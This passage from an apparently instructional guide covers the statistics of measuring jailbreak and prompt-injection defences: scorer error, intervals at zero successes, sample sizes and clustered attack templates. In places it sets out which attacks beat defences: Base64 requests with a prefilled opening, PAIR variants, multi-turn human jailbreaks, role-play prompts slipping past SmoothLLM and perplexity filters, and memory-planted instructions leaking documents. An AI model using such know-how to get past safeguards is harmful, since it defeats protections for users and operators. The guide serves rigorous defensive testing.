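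The attacker in this experiment also had no incentive to produce encoded leaks, because it kept and varied the prompts that scored highest on the same substring check, and an encoded leak would have scored nothing. The team had designed the scorer to miss leaks rather than raise false alarms. This makes a finding that a defence leaks more reliable, but it can also make a defence look safer than it is. The experiment supports the claim that the filter blocks verbatim leaks. In the sample from *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, an exact-match filter would have let through the 12 inexact disclosures, and an exact-match scorer would have missed them all.

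Jailbreak tests have the same fault if one moderation model both filters the output and scores the results, because it will miss the same harmful answers both times. Even studies of scorers can have this problem. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compared six leakage scorers, one of which applied the same rule that defined the correct answers. The paper rightly calls that scorer's agreement with those answers "definitional".

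### Correcting for scorer error

Two numbers describe a scorer's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and specificity is the share of failures that it marks as failures. If θ is the true attack success rate, the rate the scorer reports will on average be

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose that 2% of attacks really succeed against a defended model, and the scorer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 1,000 attacks it marks 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so it reports 67 successes, or 6.7%. Almost three quarters of them are false. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

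θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

In practice the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled responses, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. With a very large number of attacks, and leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is about

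√[(1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)

where se is sensitivity, sp is specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled failures and successes. When θ is small, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling work would therefore assign about ten times as many labels to failures as to successes in this example. Even with 100 labelled failures and 10 labelled successes, the 95% interval would run from 0% to about 7%. Narrowing it to one percentage point either side would take roughly 2,400 labelled failures. In a small test, it is much easier to read every response.

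False positives build up when a tester collects several responses per goal and counts the goal as broken if the scorer marks any of them as a success. With a 5% false-positive rate and ten harmless responses per goal, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the errors are independent. The tester would then count about two of the five goals in the invented test as broken, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that tries many variations of each prompt had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false positives.

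A reported attack success rate of zero could be wrong if the scorer missed successful attacks. If 2 of the 40 defended responses in the invented test were really harmful, a scorer with 90% sensitivity would have a 1% chance of missing both. That chance would be 12% with 65% sensitivity, the highest among Gao's chat models, and 88% with 6% sensitivity, the lowest.

### Errors that differ with and without the defence

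If a scorer's error rates are the same in both conditions, its errors tend to make a good defence look worse. Suppose the true success rate falls from 60% to 2%, a relative reduction of 96.7%. The scorer in the example above would report a fall from 56% to 6.7%, a reduction of only 88%.

If the scorer's error rates differ between conditions, they can bias the comparison in either direction. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this can happen even when the scorer is equally accurate in both conditions. In their example, half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports a 46% success rate. On the second, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so it reports 60%. If the first system were the second with a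 useless defence added, the defence would appear to have cut attack success by almost a quarter.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases where scorers made more errors on some kinds of answers than on others. Two scorers often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Jailbreaks that add nonsense strings to a prompt may cause rambling answers that scorers mistake for harmful ones. A defence can change the style of a model's answers just as much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no defences, but it notes that one method trains models to produce meaningless text in place of harmful content, which could confuse scorers further.

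For this reason, a tester shouldn't estimate the scorer's error rates on the undefended model and reuse them for the defended one. Lee and colleagues' correction allows reuse if the scorer's errors depend only on whether the response is a real success. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where this condition failed, in a comparison of two models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in one scorer's raw verdicts, and 33 points less accurate after both models' results were corrected with the same error rates. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful, because the scorer was close to guessing on one model's answers and no formula can correct for that.

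### Checking a scorer on a small sample

A tester can check a scorer in seven steps:

1. Write down what counts as success before seeing any results, with rulings on borderline cases such as partial answers, wrong information and misspelt recipients.
2. Save every response and tool call from both conditions, including any text that a filter blocked.
3. Sample the defended and undefended responses separately. In each condition, label every response that the scorer marked as a success and a random selection of the rest.
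4. Have two people label the sample independently, without knowing which condition a response came from. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of information leaks between agents, two outside annotators rescored 130 of the hardest outputs, including six with known answers to check their attention.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance. The team behind *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) relabelled every case where the scorer and the human label differed, without showing the reviewers the earlier verdicts. It is worth rechecking some of the agreements as well, since the scorer and a reviewer can make the same mistake.
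6. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition and, if there are enough labels, for each type of request. The scorer in *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 responses, but it missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity.
7. Fix the scorer's version, instructions and threshold before the main test, and repeat the check if any of them changes.

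The calculation in step 6 has to allow for the sampling in step 3. Suppose the scorer marks 60 of 1,000 defended responses as successes, and the reviewers find that 15 of these are real. They also read 100 of the other 940 and find one real success, which implies about nine among the 940. The scorer's sensitivity is therefore about 15/24, or roughly 61%, rather than the 15/16 obtained by ignoring the sampling. This estimate is unreliable because it depends so heavily on a single response, which is a reason to label more of the responses that the scorer did not mark.

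A good defence may leave no real successes to label, in which case the sample can't show whether the scorer would detect one. The tester can add artificial successes, such as a response that reveals a secret in encoded form or a harmful answer with the defended model's usual disclaimers. If the scorer misses these, its count of zero successes is weak evidence that the defence works.

The invented test has only 80 responses, so two people can read them all. If they confirm the 24 successes on the undefended model and find none on the defended one, scorer error is no longer a serious concern for these 40 attacks. The remaining uncertainty is about attacks the tester didn't run.

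## How many attacks a test needs

None of the 40 attacks in the invented test succeeded, so the test can only put an upper limit on the true attack success rate. We assume for now that the 40 attacks are independent draws from all the attacks the threat model covers. Attacks built from shared templates are usually related, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 independent ones would.

### Why the textbook interval collapses

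A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true rate 95% of the time. For a proportion, the textbook method starts from the standard error,

SE = √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of attacks. The interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors of this kind for evaluations of language models.

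With 0 successes in 40 attacks, the estimated success rate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean that no attack can ever work. With 2 successes in 40, the interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, although a success rate can't be negative. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the results, also gives 0% to 0% when all 40 attacks fail, because every new sample contains only failures.

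Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals are wrong. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. This gave 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The textbook and bootstrap intervals did badly in small samples. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

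That average overstates how well the textbook method would work in a test of a good defence. The method works best when the true rate is far from 0 and 1, as most of the simulated rates were. If a defence lets through 1% of attacks, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 attacks in a test will succeed. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so the method can produce an interval containing the true rate at most 63% of the time.

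### Three intervals that work at zero

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed rate reasonably likely. It uses the standard error that each candidate rate would produce, and so does not shrink to nothing when the observed rate is zero. Its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no successes, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 40 attacks that is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%.

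The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. If s attacks succeeded, the upper limit is the rate at which s or fewer successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which s or more would. Software finds both limits from the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Writing B(q; a, b) for the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the limits are

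B(0.025; s, n − s + 1) and B(0.975; s + 1, n − s)

With no successes, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The Beta posterior is a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, a description of what the tester believes before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n attacks, the updated belief is a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%:

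B(0.025; s + 1, n − s + 1) to B(0.975; s + 1, n − s + 1)

Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. For an ordinary confidence interval, 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many tests, though people often misread it as the probability that the true rate lies in the one interval they have.

| Method | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 24 |
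|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −1.8% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0% to 13.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 0.6% to 16.9% | 0% to 14.2% |
| Beta posterior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 1.5% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 13.7% |
| Exact one-sided upper bound | 7.2% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval from the Beta posterior. In their simulations, 95% intervals from both methods contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even in small tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals are guaranteed to contain it at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary. Both recommended methods take a line or two of code, and the Bayesian approach can be extended to harder cases, such as related questions or measures that are not simple averages.

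The choice of interval matters less when the sample is larger and the rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a rate of 88%, where the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. Those widths imply a sample of about 300.

When no attack succeeds, only the upper end is in doubt, so a one-sided bound is more useful than an interval. The exact method has an advantage here because the Wilson bound is too low. For 0 of 40, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound (z = 1.645) is 6.3%, but a defence that let through 6.3% of attacks would stop all 40 about 7.3% of the time, which is more than the intended 5%. The exact bound is 7.2%, and a defence that let through that share of attacks would stop all 40 about 5% of the time.

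### When the central limit theorem is good enough

Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest, and neither position supports a textbook interval for 40 attacks. Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with "a large number of questions", and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the theorem works with thousands of questions, but decline to name a minimum. They advise using more robust methods at every size because these are just as easy to use and perform no worse in large samples.

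Even 1,000 attacks can be too few for the textbook interval when the attack success rate is close to zero. If a defence lets through 0.1% of attacks, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 will succeed, and the interval will again have zero width. The textbook interval needs a test that is likely to produce a reasonable number of both successes and failures. A good defence makes successes rare, so the robust methods are safer for almost any test of one.

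Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about single success rates but not about comparisons. Arawjo ran further simulations of small tests, using artificial data and samples from real benchmarks. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues had recommended a Bayesian method for comparing two systems on the same items, but Arawjo found that an older interval, by Bonett and Price, performed better in the worst cases, gave fewer false positives and ran much faster. The lowest success rate in the artificial data for single rates was 2%, so these simulations provide little evidence about defences that let through one attack in a thousand.

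Some recent studies of defences use the better methods. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six jailbreak defences on six open models and reported Wilson intervals because several of the rates were near 0 or 1. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested prompt-injection defences and used bootstrap intervals, except where all the runs had the same outcome, where it used Wilson intervals.

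### The upper bound when nothing succeeds

The exact upper bound for a clean result needs only a little algebra. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance that all n independent attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 40 attacks succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 7.2%. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no successes. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is higher, at 8.8%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

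The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n, or 7.5% for 40 attacks. The rule works only when no attack succeeds. One success in 40 raises the exact bound to 11.3%, and two raise it to 14.9%.

The prevention rate needs a separate bound because it counts only the 24 attacks that worked on the undefended model. None of those 24 succeeded against the defence, so the upper bound on their success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%. The prevention rate could therefore be as low as about 88%, despite the observed 100%. For the same test, the lower bound on the resistance rate is 92.8%.

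Large tests give much tighter bounds. Shi and colleagues found no successful attacks in 629 scenarios when they tested PromptArmor with GPT-4.1. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.5%. The real bound is higher because many of the scenarios share a user task or an attacker's goal.

A bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Leong planted instructions in documents that an agent would read and save to its memory, then checked whether the agent later emailed a confidential document to the attacker. When the user asked only for a draft email, GPT-5.4 leaked the document in 0 of 40 runs, which gives an upper bound of 7.2%, but it almost never sent any email in those runs. In a follow-up where the user asked it to send the email, it leaked the document in 20 of 20 runs.

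### How many attacks give a useful bound

Turning the formula round gives the number of attacks needed to bring the upper bound below a chosen rate p, provided that none succeeds:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a bound of 5%, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, or 59 attacks. Bounds of 1% and 0.1% require 299 and 2,995. A bound ten times lower requires about ten times as many attacks, so a tester with a few dozen can't support a claim of 99% resistance, however good the defence is.

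A tester can also plan for a few successes:

| Upper bound to reach | Attacks needed with no successes | With one success | With two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The smallest number in each row is risky to plan around, because a good defence may still let one attack through. Suppose a defence has a true attack success rate of 1%, and the tester wants to show that the rate is below 5%. A test of 59 attacks has a 45% chance of failing to show this, because it allows no successful attacks. With 124 attacks and up to two successes allowed, the chance of failing falls to 13%.

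The tester has to choose the row and column before starting, because extending a test from 59 attacks to 93 after one success gives a second chance to reach the target.

### Showing that a defence works

It takes far fewer attacks to show that a defence has some effect than to show that little gets past it. In the invented test, 24 attacks changed from success to failure when the tester switched the defence on, and none changed the other way. The exact McNemar test, designed for paired results like these, looks only at the attacks whose outcome changed. If the defence made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of 24 changes all going the same way is

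p = 2 × (1/2)²⁴ ≈ 0.0000001

We multiply by 2 because 24 changes in the harmful direction would have been just as surprising. This p-value is extremely strong evidence that the defence stopped some attacks. But the same 40 results are also compatible with a defence that lets through 7% of attacks, and the small p-value doesn't lower that figure.

If every change is in the same direction, six are enough to meet the usual 5% threshold for significance, because the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. Five give 0.063, which is above the threshold. Arawjo recommends a less strict version of the test, called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. That halves the p-value here, so five changes would be enough.

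*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, used the exact test to compare two versions of the same 100 prompts. In one comparison on GPT-4o mini, successes fell from 54 to 1, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. In another, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, no prompt succeeded in either version, so there were no differing outcomes for the test to analyse.

The test needs the paired results for all 40 attacks. If the tester kept only the 24 that worked on the undefended model, regression to the mean could make a useless defence look effective.

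A p-value also says nothing about the size of the effect. The Bonett-Price interval estimates the fall in attack success. If b attacks stop working with the defence and c start working, it first calculates

p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

and the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n + 2)]

With b = 24, c = 0 and n = 40, the observed fall in attack success was 60 percentage points, with an interval of 41 to 74.

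### Sample sizes for comparing two rates

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Testers commonly aim for 80%. For two separate groups of attacks with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

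| True rates | Attacks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 10% | 14 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

The squared difference in the denominator explains most of the contrast. A small test can easily distinguish a useful defence from no defence, but it is very unlikely to distinguish a good defence from a slightly better one. The numbers are also slightly too low for very small tests. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for comparing two separate groups, would need about 17 attacks per group in the first row and 474 in the second.

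Leong's main experiment tested six defences on nine open models, with 40 runs for each combination. Leong chose that number to detect very large effects, and calculates that the power to distinguish a 0% attack success rate from a 10% one was only 0.21. If one group of 40 has no successes, the other must have at least 6 for the difference to be significant under Fisher's test, which happens only about a fifth of the time when the true rate is 10%. A non-significant difference in such a test is therefore weak evidence that two defences are equally good.

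Pairing can greatly reduce the number of attacks needed. Suppose one defence lets through 10% of attacks and another lets through 5%, and every attack that beats the second also beats the first. The two then differ on 5% of attacks, always in the second's favour. Since six such differences are enough for significance, about 155 paired attacks give 80% power, compared with 435 in each of two separate groups. If an attack's success against one defence is independent of its success against the other, pairing barely reduces the number needed.

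Miller gives a general formula for paired tests in which each question may be asked several times:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the two systems varies from question to question. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how random each system's answers are, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers collected per question. In Miller's main example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions.

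The formula also shows how much repeated responses can help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to under 8. Collecting more than ten would help little more, because repeats reduce only the randomness in the answers.

### Testing many defences at once

A tester who compares many defences will probably find some apparent effects by chance. If 30 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, there will be 1.5 false positives on average, and the chance of at least one is 79%.

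Pratap and colleagues ran five defences on six models against single prompts, which gives 30 comparisons with the undefended models. In 11 of them, attack success was higher with the defence on. Four of the models had refused all 100 attacks without a defence, so for those models even one success counted as an increase. The largest increase was on Phi-4, where successes rose from 24 to 38 of 100 with a defence called SmoothLLM. An ordinary test of those totals gives a p-value of about 0.03.

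The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.0017, and the increase on Phi-4 no longer qualifies. A fall from 56% to 28% on another model, Granite, would still qualify easily. Pratap and colleagues made no such adjustment, and they used tests for separate groups although they tried every defence on the same prompts. A paired test might change the conclusion in either direction. If the defence caused 14 new successes on Phi-4 and prevented none, the exact p-value would be about 0.0001. If it prevented all 24 of the original successes and caused 38 new ones, the p-value would be about 0.10. Both cases give the same totals, which is a good reason to publish the result of every attack.

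Holm's method protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does but detects more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Leong applied it to 108 comparisons, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00046. Ten comparisons passed, and in all of them the runs within each group had the same outcome, with at most one exception per group. The invented test's p-value of 0.0000001 would also pass.

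The list of comparisons should be final before the results come in. Leong registered 115 but dropped seven after finding that the model involved never carried out the attack, even when it had no defence. Leong reports that keeping them would have given 12 significant results instead of 10. When all the defences face the same attacks, their results tend to be correlated, which makes Bonferroni and Holm stricter than necessary. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which takes this correlation into account.

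### Picking the best defence

Choosing the defence with the best score causes a related problem. Suppose a tester tries ten defences on 40 attacks each, and every one of them really lets through 8%. A particular defence has only a 3.6% chance of stopping all 40, but if the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.92⁴⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 30%

Taken on its own, that defence's clean result would give an upper bound of 7.2%, which is below its true rate. The tester can allow for having picked the best of ten by dividing the 5% error by ten, which raises the bound to 1 − 0.005^(1/40), or 12.4%. The observed rate is also misleading, because the best of the ten would show an attack success rate of about 2% on average, although all ten let through 8% of attacks.

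Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on public rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models of 173 were tied at 79.2%, and correcting for the winner's curse lowered their score by 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the correction. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A ranking of defences based on 40 attacks would usually be much more biased than one based on 500 tasks.

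Results are also inflated when a developer tries many versions of one defence and reports the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied systems whose settings had been tuned on a benchmark, and found that reporting the best settings' score on the same data consistently overstated performance. Adding a standard confidence interval did not help, because the interval was centred on the inflated score.

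The simplest remedy is to choose the defence on one set of attacks and measure it on another. If the best of the ten defences stopped all 40 attacks in the first round, the tester could run 59 new ones against it. A defence that really let through 8% of attacks would have less than a 1% chance of stopping all 59. If the chosen defence stopped them all, the upper bound on the share it lets through would be just under 5%, with no correction needed for the other nine defences.

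## How varied the attacks are

The upper bound of 7.2% for the invented test assumed 40 independent attacks, but the tester wrote only 8 templates and put the same 5 goals into each. If the defence blocks a template because of its wording, it will probably block it whatever the goal is, so the other four attacks with that template add little information.

### The effective sample size

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, credits to the statistician Kish:

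design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attacks in each cluster, which is 5 if a cluster is a template, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same cluster. The correlation is 0 if one outcome gives no information about the other, and 1 if the attacks in a cluster always succeed or fail together.

Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attacks that would provide as much information. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 attacks count as about 13 independent ones. Putting that number into the formula for a clean result gives the upper bound.

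| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 22 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13 | 20% |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 31% |

These bounds are approximate when ρ is between 0 and 1, because the exact bound depends on how success rates vary between templates. If these rates follow a Beta distribution, as in the clustered tests that Bowyer and colleagues simulated, ρ = 0.5 gives a bound of about 16%, so 20% is somewhat cautious.

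Writing new templates helps much more than adding goals to the same ones, which soon stops helping. With 8 templates and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 8/0.5 = 16, so even thousands of goals would not bring the bound below 17%.

Attacks also cluster by goal, since a model may refuse one request however it is worded and readily grant another. When both kinds of clustering matter, the design effect for the invented test is roughly 1 + 4ρ₁ + 7ρ₂, where ρ₁ is the correlation within templates and ρ₂ is the correlation within goals. With ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.1, the 40 attacks are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the bound is 24%.

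Miller gives a real example of clustering from a maths benchmark of 250 questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.62 percentage points after allowing for clustering and 0.86 without. Squaring the ratio of these standard errors gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 items carried as much information as about 700 independent ones, and ρ was about 0.28. Translated attacks may be more or less alike than translated maths questions, but a tester shouldn't count them as independent. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

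Whether templates should count as clusters depends on the claim. *GYROval* cites work showing that the need for a correction comes from how the sample was drawn, not only from the correlation. If the tester wants to know only about these eight templates, they are not a sample from a larger set, and only the goals need the correction. A claim about attacks in general needs the correction for templates too, because they are then a sample of all those an attacker might use.

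### Estimating the correlation

A test in which every attack fails gives no information about ρ. Every template in the invented test has 0 successes out of 5 against the defence, which could happen whether ρ is 0 or 1. Miller's clustered standard error doesn't help either, because it is zero when every attack fails.

The tester therefore has to estimate ρ from the undefended runs. Suppose the 24 successes were spread over the eight templates as 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 0. A standard estimate compares the variation between templates with the variation within them. Write k for the number of templates, pᵢ for the success rate of template i, and p̄ for the overall rate. Then:

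- between = m Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (k − 1) = 0.8
- within = m Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [k(m − 1)] = 0.125
- ρ = (between − within) / [between + (m − 1) × within] = 0.675/1.3 = 0.52

If every template had produced exactly three successes, the estimate would have been below zero, which is no sign of clustering at all.

Eight templates are too few to estimate ρ precisely. An approximate 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which puts the upper bound on attack success between about 13% and 28%. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, because with fewer clusters they tend to be too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage across the sample sizes they tried.

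The defence can also change ρ. A filter that recognises seven of the eight templates might block every attack that uses those seven and none that use the eighth. ρ would then be close to 1, even if it was low without the defence. A careful report would give both the bound for ρ = 1 and the bound based on the ρ estimated without the defence.

This problem affects the prevention rate more than the resistance rate. In this example, the 24 attacks that worked without the defence came from seven templates. If ρ = 1, they count as 7 attacks, and the upper bound on their success rate against the defence rises from 11.7% to 35%.

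### How much depends on the settings

Many published attacks are really families with adjustable settings, and a test that uses one setting may misjudge the family. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures of this:

- variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate
- union coverage = the share of harmful requests that at least one variant gets the model to answer

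Variant sensitivity is 0 if all the variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage describes an attacker who tries every variant.

The first experiment used PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until another model answers it. It tested PAIR's three standard templates, each with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, on 100 harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests with three rounds. The mean over all nine combinations was 39.7%, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.425. With three rounds, the three templates together succeeded on 88% of requests.

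The other two templates reached 53% and 55% with three rounds. If the three templates had succeeded independently, together they would have succeeded on about 93% of requests. If the best template had succeeded on every request that the others did, the total would have been 69%. The observed 88% is much closer to the figure for independence, so for this attack and model the weaker templates succeeded on many requests where the best one failed. Some of the gain must come from having three tries at each request, and running the best template three times would show how much.

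The second attack teaches the model a code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 settings on Mistral 7B, the attack succeeded on 15.9% of requests on average and 81% with the best setting, and every request succeeded with at least one setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting succeeded on only 17% of requests, but 43% succeeded with at least one setting. Testing a defence on Llama against the best setting alone would therefore miss most of the requests that the attack can unlock.

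Maple and colleagues answer two objections to reporting results for several settings. The first is that the best setting matters most, since an attacker would use it. They agree that it is worth reporting, but its results don't show which requests get through only under other settings. The second is that testing several settings takes too many resources. Their request covers only settings that researchers have already run, and many researchers try several before choosing one to report.

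Small changes to the surrounding prompt can matter just as much. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They varied whether the prompt included a safety-minded system prompt, a line telling the model how to begin its answer, and the attack itself. One attack wrote the request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. On a version of Zephyr 7B, it succeeded 96% of the time with the line about how to begin and never without it. A tester who left out that line would have concluded that Base64 attacks don't work on this model.

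Other changes had smaller effects that differed between models. Removing the system prompt raised the Base64 attack's success on Llama 3 8B from 1.5% to 6.5%, but lowered it on the same Zephyr model from 96.2% to 92.9%. Some of the variation is noise, since the reported rates for one unchanged configuration of Llama 2 range from 22.1% to 24.2%. Machado and colleagues also reviewed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that at most 10% used statistical tests to analyse their attack success rates.

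### Attack families that nobody tested

The design effect corrects for having too few independent examples of the attacks in the sample, but no interval can correct for an attack family that was never sampled. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists as separate requirements that a test have enough trials to distinguish a real difference from noise and that its inputs represent those the system will receive in use. A million role-play prompts would meet the first requirement but give no information about encoded requests.

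Multi-turn attacks by people are a well-documented example. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues tested four defences on 240 harmful requests in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. One defence was latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity. Against it, the best of six automated single-turn attacks succeeded on 5.8% of the requests, and at least one of the six succeeded on 10.0%. If the requests were independent, the upper bound on the 10.0% figure would be about 14%. Experienced human attackers, who could hold a conversation with the model, succeeded on 75.4%.

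The bound was fair for those six attacks, but it didn't apply to people in conversation. The human attackers also had other advantages, including up to 30 minutes per attempt and sometimes a second or third person to try again, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates too closely.

Pratap and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap by asking what assumptions about attacks each defence relies on. Several well-known defences were built to stop machine-optimised strings of odd characters added to a harmful request. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the responses. In published tests, this cut the success rate of such strings to below 1%. But a role-play scenario keeps its meaning when a few letters change, so this method is less likely to disrupt it.

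Pratap and colleagues therefore collected 100 prompts that work by their meaning, from more than 40 public sources. Averaged over six models, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% with each of five defences. With SmoothLLM, the average was 15.2%. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds, because they read like ordinary English. The prompts had not been adapted to target each defence, so getting past the defences didn't require a sophisticated attacker.

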